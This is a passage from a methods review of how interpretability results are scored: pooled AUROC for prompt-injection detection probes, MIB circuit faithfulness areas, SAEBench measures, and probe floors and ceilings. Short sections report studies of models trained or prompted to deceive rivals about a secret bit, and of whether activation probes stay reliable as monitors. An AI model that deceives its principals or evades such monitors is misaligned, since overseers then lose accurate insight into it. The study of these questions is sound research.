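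Switching from averaging group scores to merging the groups' predictions can also raise one score while lowering another. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with one group of 10 cases and another of 90. Averaging the two groups' scores with equal weight gives 85.0% accuracy and 73.3% F1, while merging their predictions gives 81.0% accuracy and 79.6% F1. F1 is not a simple average over cases, so knowing the group sizes is not enough to predict whether it will rise or fall.

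### Pooled AUROC and per-dataset AUROC

A pooled AUROC compares every positive with every negative, including those from other datasets. It is therefore a weighted average over pairs of datasets:

pooled AUROC = Σ uₐ v_b A_ab

Here uₐ is the share of all positives that come from dataset a, v_b is the share of all negatives that come from dataset b, and A_ab is the probability that a random positive from a scores above a random negative from b. Only the terms with a = b measure ranking within a dataset.

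Suppose two datasets have the same size, but one is 90% positive and the other 10% positive. A probe that only detects which dataset an example comes from gives a score of 1 to everything in the mostly positive dataset and 0 to everything in the other. All examples within each dataset tie, so both AUROCs are 0.5. When the datasets are merged, 81% of the positive-negative pairs have a positive from the mostly positive dataset and a negative from the other, and the probe orders these correctly. Another 18% are ties and 1% are in the wrong order. Ties count as half, so the pooled AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90.

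Pooling can also hide good performance. Suppose both datasets are the same size and half positive, and a probe ranks each one perfectly but scores every example in one dataset above every example in the other. A quarter of the positive-negative pairs then combine a positive from the low-scoring dataset with a negative from the high-scoring one. The probe ranks all of these pairs in the wrong order, so the pooled AUROC is 0.75.

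*Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) shows mathematically that when one source has uniformly higher scores, pooling raises AUROC above its value within each source only if positives are sufficiently more common in that source.

By this formula, the pooled score for Fomin's datasets depends little on ranking within a dataset, because only about 2% of the possible pairs of a malicious and a benign prompt come from the same dataset. With random splits, a detector that identified only which dataset a prompt came from, and ranked datasets by their share of malicious prompts, would have a pooled AUROC of about 0.97 despite an AUROC of 0.5 on every mixed dataset. The real probe's 0.996 in that test is much less impressive against this baseline.

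LODO creates another problem for pooling because each dataset's predictions come from a separately trained probe. About 98% of the pairs therefore compare outputs from two different probes. *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation* (2012) points out that merging predictions this way assumes the models' probabilities are calibrated.

Separately trained probes can differ systematically, which can distort a pooled AUROC. For example, with 100 examples, half of them positive, a separate probe can be trained for each held-out example on the other 99. If each probe learns only the share of positives in its training data, it gives a held-out positive a score of 49/99 and a held-out negative a score of 50/99. Every negative then scores above every positive, so the pooled AUROC is 0 instead of 0.5.

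A milder version of this bias appears in real data. *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (2026) used people's eye movements to tell native from non-native readers, then shuffled the labels so that there was nothing to learn. The average within-fold AUROC stayed near 0.5, but the pooled AUROC fell to 0.41 when the test folds had different shares of each class. Fomin's probes were trained with equal total weight on the two classes, which should remove most of this bias but does not remove other differences in scale between probes.

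Averaging the AUROC of each held-out dataset avoids comparing scores from different probes. For Fomin's SAE probes, the average over datasets with both classes was 0.867 and the pooled AUROC was 0.838, although the two figures come from slightly different training settings. But the average leaves out the 11 single-class datasets, for which AUROC is undefined.

*Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) describes how to avoid this problem for individual examples by holding out one positive and one negative together and comparing them only with each other. A researcher could do the same with whole datasets. Fomin's collection has six all-malicious and five all-benign datasets, so holding out every malicious-benign pair would require 30 probes. Each comparison would use a single probe's outputs, though a high score could still come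 from an irrelevant difference between the two datasets, such as prompt length.

Averages of AUPRC need even more care, because a dataset with many positives can raise the average without any better ranking.

### Easy datasets in an average

If two methods score near 100% on most tasks, averaging over all tasks makes their differences on the remaining ones look small. For example, a 10-point difference on one of ten tasks becomes a 1-point difference in the mean.

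Fomin argues that near-perfect results on benign datasets dilute the gap between random splits and LODO, which is 8.4 points overall but 12.5 points on five selected mixed datasets. This would be true of an average of per-dataset gaps, but the 8.4 points are the difference between two pooled AUROCs. The five benign datasets affect a pooled score differently, by supplying 73% of the negatives, most of which are easy to classify.

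The dilution is clearer in accuracy. Fomin's raw-activation probe averaged 75.2% on the 12 held-out datasets that contain malicious prompts and 93.5% on the five benign ones. Including the benign datasets raises the mean to 80.6%. An operator may well care about both groups, but the combined figure mixes missed attacks with false alarms in proportions that depend on how many datasets of each kind were available.

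The 12.5-point figure also depends on excluding BIPIA, the sixth mixed dataset, which Fomin left out because it is 95% malicious. With BIPIA included, the gap is 41.1 points. Fomin does not say which score these two figures measure. The 41.1-point gap cannot be an average of the main probe's accuracy gaps, because that probe was at least 63.1% accurate on each mixed dataset when that dataset was held out, so no gap could exceed 37 points.

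Saturated tasks can hide differences between SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* trained SAEs on synthetic activations built from known directions, so it could measure how well each SAE recovered those directions. Probes on 16 latents detected single concepts with more than 99% accuracy for almost every SAE, while the average similarity between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

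### Areas under the faithfulness curve

Combining scores is also a problem for circuits, because researchers have to choose a circuit size as well as a set of tasks. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), combines results across circuit sizes so that comparisons between methods don't depend on a single size.

The benchmark uses four tasks: identifying indirect objects, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, answering multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and answering school science questions from the ARC dataset. Researchers search for circuits using public data, then upload them for evaluation on a private test set. For the indirect-object task, the private sentences use names and objects absent from the public data. This distribution shift is mild, but it can reveal when a circuit depends on particular names.

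For each task and model, a method supplies circuits of increasing size. Let f(k) be the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share k of the model's edges. The benchmark's two scores are

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

with k running from 0 to 1. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and zero is best. CPR suits a search for components that help the model do the task. CMD suits an attempt to explain everything the model does on the task, including components that make it worse.

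Mueller and colleagues measure f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and join the points with straight lines. This trapezoidal rule weights each size by half the distance between its two neighbours, or by half the distance to its only neighbour at either end.

| Share of edges kept | Weight in the area |
|---|---|
| 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and 1% together | 0.014 |
| 2% | 0.020 |
| 5% | 0.040 |
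| 10% | 0.075 |
| 20% | 0.200 |
| 50% | 0.400 |
| 100% | 0.250 |

Circuits with up to 5% of the edges account for only 7.4% of the weight in the CMD score, although they are the ones people are most likely to understand. Suppose one method recovers none of the behaviour at 5% or below and all of it from 10% upwards, while another recovers 90% at every size below the full model. Their CMD scores would be almost equal, at 0.074 and 0.075, even though only the second method finds a small circuit that works.

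The full model always has a faithfulness of 1, so the largest circuit size adds nothing to CMD and a constant 0.25 to CPR. A method that recovers nothing until it includes every edge therefore gets a CMD of about 0.75. Random circuits had CMDs between 0.68 and 0.75, so they recovered almost nothing. Some node-based methods also recovered almost nothing on Llama-3.1-8B, where they had a CPR of 0.26.

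CPR has no upper limit because faithfulness can exceed 1, so a method can improve its CPR by finding circuits that favor the right answer much more strongly than the full model does. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) divides CPR into the area below 1 and the excess above it. The excess accounted for most of the CPR lead of one method, MAttr. On the paper's own tasks, MAttr had the best CPR and the worst CMD of the methods compared, and its average curve started below the others at small circuit sizes.

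### One outlying score and several missing ones

Teams submitted methods to the benchmark in a 2025 shared task. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report private-test scores for the submissions and for several of the benchmark's baselines in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*.

One of the strongest baselines is EAP-IG-inputs, from *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024). Like Rai and colleagues' method, it scores edges from averaged gradients. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) keeps this kind of score but changes how edges are chosen. Its method drops edges whose scores change sign across resamples of the training data, and reserves part of the circuit for the edges with the most positive scores. It then chooses the circuit by integer linear programming (ILP) instead of adding edges greedily. Nine combinations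 of task and model have CMD scores for both methods.

| Task and model | EAP-IG-inputs | ILP method |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Indirect object, Gemma-2 2B | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 2B | 0.06 | 0.07 |
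| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Science (easy), Gemma-2 2B | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| **Mean** | **0.047** | **0.080** |
| **Median** | **0.04** | **0.03** |

EAP-IG-inputs has the better mean, and the ILP method has the better median. Each wins three of the nine comparisons, with three ties. The whole difference in means comes from the score of 0.45 for multiple choice on Llama-3.1. Without that row, the means are 0.035 and 0.034. The medians differ by 0.01, the smallest possible difference between scores with two decimals, so the median is no evidence that the ILP method is better.

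The 0.45 could reflect a real weakness or bad luck. The multiple-choice task has only 110 training prompts and 50 private test prompts, compared with 10,000 and 1,000 for the indirect-object task. Repeating the search on resampled training prompts would help show which explanation is right. Until someone does this, leaving the row out is as hard to justify as letting it decide the comparison.

The ILP method has the higher CPR in seven of the same nine combinations, including multiple choice on Llama-3.1, where its CMD is poor. Its mean CPR is 1.74, against 1.68. The two scores need not come from the same circuits. On the indirect-object task in Gemma-2, EAP-IG-inputs has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. A single faithfulness curve could not produce both, because an area of 3.20 under the curve leaves an area of at least 2.2 between the curve and 1. Researchers rank edges differently for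 the two measures. As Hanna and colleagues explain, keeping the edges with the highest signed scores gives a better-performing circuit but discards edges that matter because they lower performance.

The ILP method has no score for the easy or the challenging science questions on Llama-3.1. EAP-IG-inputs scored 0.11 and 0.22 on them, which raises its mean from 0.047 over the nine combinations both methods share to 0.068 over all eleven. Lower scores are better, so a mean over every available result would penalise EAP-IG-inputs for having been tested on the harder tasks.

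Restricting the comparison to shared combinations can also change which method ranks first. EAP-IG-activations, a variant that averages gradients over internal activations, has a mean of 0.041 on the nine shared combinations, better than either method in the table. Its mean over all eleven is 0.095, because it scored 0.30 and 0.37 on the two sets of science questions.

Another submission, Hybrid-Ens, combines the scores of four methods. Its mean of 0.030 is the lowest of any method, but it covers only three combinations, on the two smallest models. On those three, the ILP method averages 0.037 and EAP-IG-inputs 0.043, so Hybrid-Ens is still ahead, but by much less than the overall means suggest.

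Arad and colleagues warn that a missing score does not necessarily mean a method needs too much compute for larger models. The team may have lacked memory or run out of time before the deadline. Researchers can still check whether the missing results could change a conclusion. For example, ILP's two missing scores would have to total at most 0.03 for its mean over all eleven combinations to match that of EAP-IG-inputs. The best scores that any method reported for those two combinations were 0.11 and 0.18.

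### Averages over prompts, layers and latents

A score for a single task is often already an average. For circuits, researchers can calculate faithfulness for each prompt and average the ratios, or they can sum the numerators and denominators across prompts and divide once. Suppose the full model exceeds its ablated baseline by 2 on one prompt and 0.05 on another, and the circuit recovers 1.8 on the first and −0.15 on the second. The ratios are 0.9 and −3, which average −1.05, while the ratio of the totals is 1.65 / 2.05 = 0.80.

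Wu and colleagues prefer the ratio of totals for judging circuit searches, because the searches add up edge scores over prompts and because very small denominators distort the average ratio. However, opposite errors cancel in the ratio of totals. If a circuit recovers half the effect on one prompt and one and a half times the effect on another, and the denominators are equal, the ratio of totals is a perfect 1.

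MIB's second track has a similar problem with combining scores across layers. It tests methods for locating a variable, such as the answer to a multiple-choice question, by replacing part of an activation with its value from another prompt and checking whether the output changes as predicted. On the easy science questions, a method that learns directions for the answer variable in Gemma-2 averaged 88% over layers, compared with 63% for swapping the entire activation vector. In each method's best layer, however, swapping the entire vector scored 100% and the learned directions scored 94%. A method that works in only some layers can have a high best score and a low average, so the average shows how much the method depends on choosing the right layer.

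For an SAE, the question is how much each latent should count. If latent j has an interpretability score sⱼ, such as how well its description predicts when it fires, and it fires on a share pⱼ of tokens, the two natural averages over M latents are

uniform = (1/M) Σ sⱼ

frequency-weighted = Σ pⱼ sⱼ / Σ pⱼ

The uniform average is the expected score of a latent picked at random from the dictionary. The weighted average is the expected score of the latent behind an activation picked at random from a body of text. The two averages can be very different because some latents fire thousands of times more often than others.

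Smith and colleagues give an extreme example, in which most latents each respond to one pair of words and a small remainder reconstruct everything else. If 96,000 word-pair latents score 1, and 4,000 others fire on every token and score 0, the uniform average is 0.96. On any token, at most one word-pair latent fires alongside the 4,000 uninterpretable ones, so the weighted average is below 0.001, and a researcher looking at the active latents on a real prompt would understand almost none of them.

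The choice of average also mattered for real SAEs. The DeepMind team compared several designs, including a version of its JumpReLU SAE with an extra training penalty on latents that fire very often. Uniform averages showed no clear pattern. With frequency weighting, nearly all the SAEs became less interpretable as more latents were active per token, though the JumpReLU versions improved again at the high end. The version with the extra penalty tended to score better than the standard JumpReLU SAE.

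The team is not sure this version is an improvement. Frequent latents may represent something meaningful that nobody has managed to interpret, and the penalty may just split one obscure latent into several. Weighting by frequency also gives almost no influence to rare latents, including any that respond to deception or dangerous requests. The team recommends plotting both averages.

### Separate measures in SAEBench

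In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) decided against an overall score. They evaluated more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight measures, grouped under concept detection, interpretability, reconstruction and the separation of different concepts. They argue that no meaningful single score exists, because users have different priorities and the measures differ in scale and noise. Any weighting would be arbitrary and could conceal trade-offs.

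Their results include several such trade-offs. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries at several levels of detail, did best on five of the eight measures at typical sparsity, but reconstructed activations slightly less well than some other designs. The older ReLU design did worse than the others on five measures but gave the best results for probes on a single latent when more than 200 latents were active per token. Matryoshka's advantage at removing an unwanted correlation from a classifier also depended on the model, appearing on Gemma-2-2B but not on the much smaller Pythia-160M.

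Even some of the separate scores are averages. RAVEL tests whether an intervention can change a single fact in the model, such as which country Paris is in, without changing related facts. Its score averages how often the intended change succeeds and how well the other facts are preserved. An intervention that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would never make the intended change but would leave all the other facts intact.

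Reporting measures separately helps only if each one is informative. For *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin ran SAEBench's tests five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. He calculated that two single-run scores must differ by about 3.93 times the standard deviation of the five scores for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level.

| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
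|---|---|---|
| Probe on one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Probe on one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether deleting a few latents removes an unwanted pattern from a biased probe. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether deleting the latents for one class harms only that class's probe. With 500 latents, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, which would suggest that training made them worse. On synthetic data, 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored higher on SCR, at its standard setting of ten latents, than an SAE whose latents matched the true directions exactly. Chanin recommends against using either test.

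This weakens part of the case for Matryoshka SAEs, since SCR and TPP are two of the five measures on which they did best. It also shows that averaging the eight raw scores is risky, because the measures with the widest spread would influence the ranking most, and some of them vary widely because they are noisy.

The measures agreed more when the SAEs differed more. Across four SAEs with deliberately large differences, the average rank correlation between measures was 0.44. Across four versions of the Matryoshka design, it was 0.08, or almost no agreement. On nine measures, the best version was different for each of three training seeds. Researchers often compare small changes to a design, and they would mostly be choosing whichever version had a lucky seed.

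### What a results table should contain

A table for probes should have one row per dataset, with the number of positives and negatives and each method's score on familiar and held-out data. The score can be AUROC if the dataset has both classes, but must be a detection rate or a false positive rate at a stated threshold if it has only one. Averaging these different metrics as "accuracy" gives a number that is hard to interpret. Researchers who also report a pooled score should state whether it comes from one probe or several, and include the score of a detector that knows only the source of each prompt.

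For circuits, each row is a combination of task and model. Each row needs the faithfulness at a few small circuit sizes, the area under the faithfulness curve, and the score of random circuits of the same size. A blank cell should have a reason beside it, such as a lack of memory or a model that cannot do the task. Any average should include only the combinations that all the compared methods completed, but the table should still show the other results.

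Every score needs an estimate of its uncertainty. Repeated runs on the same test data measure the randomness of the method, but not the uncertainty from using a limited number of prompts or datasets, so researchers should also resample these. To compare two methods, they should calculate the difference in score on each dataset and report the mean, median and worst difference, because two methods with the same average score can still differ by 30 points on individual datasets.

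## Telling a weaker representation from less informative data

A probe can score lower on new data for three reasons. The direction it learned may no longer match the property, even though the activations still contain the property. The model may represent the property less well on the new inputs. Or the new inputs may contain less information about the property, so no method could predict it as well as before. Researchers can separate these causes by refitting the probe on the new data and working out the best score any method could get from the inputs.

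| Cause of the lower score | Score of a refitted probe | Best possible score from the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction no longer fits | Recovers | About the same |
| The model represents the property less well | Stays low | About the same |
| The inputs contain less information | Stays low | Falls |

More than one cause can apply at once.

### What refitting can settle

Refitted probes did well in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, so most of the loss there came from a changed direction. *How well do truth probes generalise?* scores the same comparison by dividing a transferred probe's accuracy by that of a probe trained directly on the new dataset. Of the probing methods tested, 36% recovered more than 80% of the directly trained probe's accuracy.

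*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes two cases in which further training of a model, rather than new data, made existing probes less accurate. In one, the training objective removed information from the activations, and freshly trained probes lost accuracy too. In the other, only the direction encoding the information changed, and an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) restored the old probes' performance in all nine tests. Fitting the map required paired activations but no labels.

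How far a direction has moved does not reliably predict how well the old probe will work, so the probe itself still needs to be tested. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), distillation rotated a model's safety direction by 30.5° to 35.1°. If rotation were the only source of loss and the two classes formed round clusters with equal spread, the old probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the new model's class separation, where θ is the angle of rotation. That would be 82–86%, but the old probe kept 88–98% on the four distilled models.

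Refitting can also lower a probe's score when the representation hasn't weakened. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) used a game in which the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu ran Llama-3.1-8B with 14 variants of the system prompt, trained a new probe on the ally conversations for each, and tested it on the rival ones. AUROC for the true bit ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some prompts made the model hide the truth, but a single probe trained on a reference prompt scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same rival conversations. In the most extreme case, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986, although both were perfect on held-out ally conversations.

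In conversations with an ally, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on these conversations could learn either one. With a rival they are opposites, so a probe that tracks the expected answer ranks the conversations backwards. Training on both kinds of conversation removes the ambiguity. On a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned through rewards to deceive rivals, ally-only probes averaged 0.006 at the final layer, while probes trained on both kinds scored 1.000. The latter had about twice as many training examples and may only have detected a copy of the bit from the prompt. Still, a score far below chance doesn't prove that the information is gone. Refitting a probe is informative only if the new data include examples where the property differs from its likely stand-ins.

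This matters for claims that a model's knowledge is fragile. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that truthfulness representations degrade under superficial changes such as punctuation noise, across probing methods, model families and datasets. Less informative inputs probably don't explain the result, since a statement with odd punctuation usually keeps its meaning. But a lower probe score supports the paper's conclusion only if a suitably refitted probe also does worse.

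### Floor, ceiling and headroom

When a refitted probe still scores low, the model may represent the target more weakly, or the data may contain less information about it. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes comparing the score with two reference points. For a numerical target, the score is R², the share of the target's variance that the predictions explain. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

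Let T be the target, I the full input to the model, and O a simpler part or description of that input, which the researcher chooses. Then

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

U = (probe R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Var(T | O) is the uncertainty about T that remains once O is known. The floor is therefore the best possible R² from the simple inputs, and the ceiling is the best possible R² from everything the model receives. The gap between them is the headroom, and U is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers. A probe can't beat the ceiling, because the model computes its activations from the input. A probe can score below the floor, but such a score gives no evidence that the model has extracted anything beyond O.

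An R² of 0.6 gives a U of 0.13 if the floor is 0.55 and the ceiling is 0.95, but a U of 0.92 if the floor is 0.05 and the ceiling is 0.65. In scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, Garg found two datasets on which a probe had different scores but recovered similar shares of the headroom. On one, the probe scored 0.81 and sequencing depth alone, a technical property of the measurements, gave 0.60, so the probe recovered 57% of the headroom. On the other, the probe scored 0.57 with a floor of 0.13, recovering 52%.

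### The meta-analysis experiment

A meta-analysis combines several studies of the same effect. In Garg's simulation, each of 32 studies reports an estimate xᵢ and a sampling variance σᵢ², which reflects its limited sample. The true effect also differs between studies, with a variance τ² that no study reports. The appropriate weight for study i is

wᵢ = 1 / (σᵢ² + τ²)

Garg trained small transformers to predict the overall effect from the estimates and sampling variances. To weight the studies well, a model has to infer τ² from how much the estimates vary. The main probe target is log S₁, where S₁ is the sum of the weights. The floor uses only the sampling variances, and the ceiling also uses the estimates. Because the simulation's equations are known, Garg could calculate both by numerical integration.

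The shifted data contain smaller, noisier studies. Sampling accounts for a median of 71% of a study's variance, up from 31% before the shift, and the range of τ² triples. The table gives results for the largest model, averaged over five seeds.

| | log S₁, familiar data | log S₁, shifted data | τ², familiar data | τ², shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe R² | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
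| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| U | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

R² and the best possible score fell by similar proportions, and the probe recovered about the same share of the headroom as before. The small rises in U are within the variation between seeds. R² alone would make the representation seem to have become much worse.

The published U values cover only the largest model. Applying the same floors and ceilings to the probe scores for log S₁ in the smaller models gives a less clear result.

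| Parameters | R², familiar data | R², shifted data | U, familiar data | U, shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,537 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| 100,225 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 200,193 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 793,601 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

In the model with 25,537 parameters, the representation does seem to have become weaker. If U had stayed at 0.73, its score would have dropped to 0.36 instead of 0.29, so the data account for about three-quarters of the fall and the model for the rest. (Garg leaves an even smaller model out of the comparison, because probes could not reliably predict log S₁ or τ² from its activations even on familiar data.)

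Garg does not say whether the probes were refitted on the shifted data, but they probably were, judging by the scores. If every prediction is off by half a standard deviation in the same direction, R² falls by 0.25. The largest model's probe was only 0.07 below the ceiling, so its average error was at most about a quarter of a standard deviation, even though S₁ was typically around six times smaller on the shifted data. A probe trained only on the familiar data would be unlikely to extrapolate that well. If the probes were refitted, the experiment shows that the activations still contained most of the available information, but not that a probe trained on the familiar data would have kept working, which is what someone running a monitor needs to know.

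The model's own predictions did get worse. The largest model's squared error rose twelvefold. It went from 3% above the error of an oracle that knows τ² to about twice the oracle's error. Part of this gap may be unavoidable, because τ² is harder to infer from the shifted data. Garg did not compute the lowest error possible without knowing τ². But the model may also have made poor use of information that its activations contained. U can't distinguish these cases, because a probe measures what can be decoded from the activations, not what the model uses. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) found in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* that language models' probing accuracy for syntax did not explain their performance on tests of syntax.

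An estimated ceiling can also distort U. When Garg used only linear predictors, the estimated ceiling on familiar data was 0.63 instead of 0.82, and U rose to 0.95. U on the shifted data was 0.96, so the estimate distorted the comparison between datasets less than it distorted the value of U itself. For large language models, there is no exact ceiling to check an estimate against, and it is unclear how far results from such small transformers apply to them.

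### Two ways to lose headroom

In the simulation, the target depends on the sampling variances O and on a hidden variable Z, here τ². The reported estimates, X, provide extra evidence about Z. Garg proves that headroom can vanish in two ways.

The target may hardly depend on Z. If L(O) is the fastest rate at which T can change with Z, then

headroom ≤ E[L(O)² Var(Z | O)] / Var(T)

When the sampling variances are much larger than τ², for example, τ² barely affects the weights. The sampling variances alone then predict S₁, so the floor rises towards the ceiling. A probe's R² could even increase under such a shift while giving less evidence about what the model has inferred.

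Alternatively, X may reveal little about Z. If M is the largest change that Z can make to T, and MI(X; Z | O) is the information that X provides about Z beyond O, then

headroom ≤ M² · MI(X; Z | O) / (2 Var(T))

Here the best achievable score falls towards the baseline. The information that one study provides about τ² is proportional to 1 / (σᵢ² + τ²)², so tripling a study's total variance reduces that information to a ninth.

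The shift in the experiment could have worked in either way. The floor rose by only 0.08 while the ceiling fell by 0.35, so the main cause was that the estimates contained less information about τ². The floor probably stayed low because the range of τ² had tripled, so τ² still had a large effect on the weights.

### Four published claims

Garg also computed floors for four well-known probing studies. For the three that use text, the floor comes from a classifier or regressor whose only inputs are short sequences of letters or words. The ceiling is unknown, because predicting a city's location from its name takes knowledge of the world, so Garg sets it to 1. The values of U are approximate, because setting the ceiling to 1 tends to make U too low, while a weak text classifier makes the floor too low and U too high.

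Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) trained linear probes on Llama-2's activations to predict the coordinates of named places. The scores below are R².

| Places | Floor from spelling | Probe, 7B model | Probe, 70B model | U, 7B | U, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| United States | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.17 | 0.04 |

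Spelling predicts a lot, but the world and US probes clearly do better. For New York City, the names often contain boroughs and numbers, and the probes do no better than spelling. Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that larger models may form maps of a city, but the 70B model's better score could also come from better use of clues in the names.

The second claim concerns Othello-GPT, a model trained on the moves of the board game Othello, in which placing a disc can flip the opponent's discs. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained probes to predict whether each square is black, white or empty. Garg's floor, which uses who placed each disc but ignores flips, has an accuracy of 0.80. The ceiling really is 1 here, because the moves determine the board. In Garg's replication, a linear probe scored 0.74, below the floor, while a nonlinear one scored 0.89 and recovered 45% of the headroom. Nanda,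 Lee and Wattenberg (2023) had instead labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. With those labels, a linear probe scored 0.99 against a floor of 0.81, which is strong evidence that the activations encode the effect of flips.

In the Othello example, U also depends heavily on the choice of baseline. If the baseline uses only the move number and the square's position, the floor drops to 0.62, and the linear black-or-white probe has a U of 0.33 instead of −0.30. Garg recommends choosing the baseline before looking at the probe scores, or reporting a series of increasingly rich baselines.

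Marks and Tegmark (2023) reported that a linear direction separates true statements from false ones. On statements comparing two numbers by size, a classifier that sees only the wording is already 97–99% accurate, so a probe trained and tested on them can do almost no better. Transfer to another dataset is a better test, because clues in the wording of number comparisons don't help with translations. The table gives accuracies, with chance at 0.50.

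| Training data → test data | Wording only | Probe, 13B model | Probe, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons, both kinds → Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| City locations, plain and negated → negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| City locations → negated city locations | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" → "smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the first two rows, the wording-only classifier falls to chance and the probes stay near 100%, with a U of at least 0.92. On most of the other truth datasets, wording predicts little even without transfer, so it can't explain high accuracy there. But a probe trained on city locations could still be detecting that a city and a country often appear together in text. Negated statements guard against this, because pairs that often appear together then make the statement false.

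In the last two rows, clues from the training data reverse in the test data, which puts the wording-only classifier well below chance. U isn't meaningful there, so Garg compares the raw scores. Some of the probes also fell below chance. Training on statements together with their opposites seems to help, much as training on allies and rivals did in Jayabahu's game.

The weakest of the four claims is that Llama-2-Chat's activations reveal an internal model of the user. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) used the activations to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94–98% accuracy. A classifier that sees only the wording scored 92–98%. The conversations came from language models told to play users with those attributes, so the text usually contained the answer. Because the wording classifier leaves only 2–8 points for improvement, differences of a point or two move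 U between 0.27 and −0.24, and the data can neither establish nor rule out a user model.

Other teams have found both small and large gaps between probes and text-only classifiers. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a text-only classifier came within 0.01–0.03 AUROC of the probes on Gemma and within 0.03–0.08 on Llama. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a classifier trained on word statistics from synthetic data did significantly worse than the probe on the evaluation datasets.

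### Control tasks and conditional probing

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) addressed the related problem of whether a probe reads a property from the activations or learns the task by itself. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, so every "dog" might count as category 12. A probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

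A linear probe predicting parts of speech from the language model ELMo scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because words are easier to identify from the first layer.

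*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe alone. Its prompting-based probe scored 74.5% on the control task, which would make it the least selective method tested, but the paper's other results suggested otherwise. Activations that identify the word make the random labels easier to learn, so control accuracy depends on the model as well as the probe.

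Researchers still use control tasks and adapt the labels to the likely shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) examines probes that predict which hidden states from a chain of thought will recover an answer when patched in. States from earlier positions succeed more often, so one control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama and 0.263 on Qwen.

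Control tasks don't measure how well a probe could do from the wording alone. A probe for user attributes could predict the real labels well and fail on random ones, which would give it high selectivity, while still detecting nothing beyond the wording.

Conditional probing is closer to Garg's method. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, measure what a representation adds to a baseline B:

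gain = Perf([B; representation]) − Perf([B; 0])

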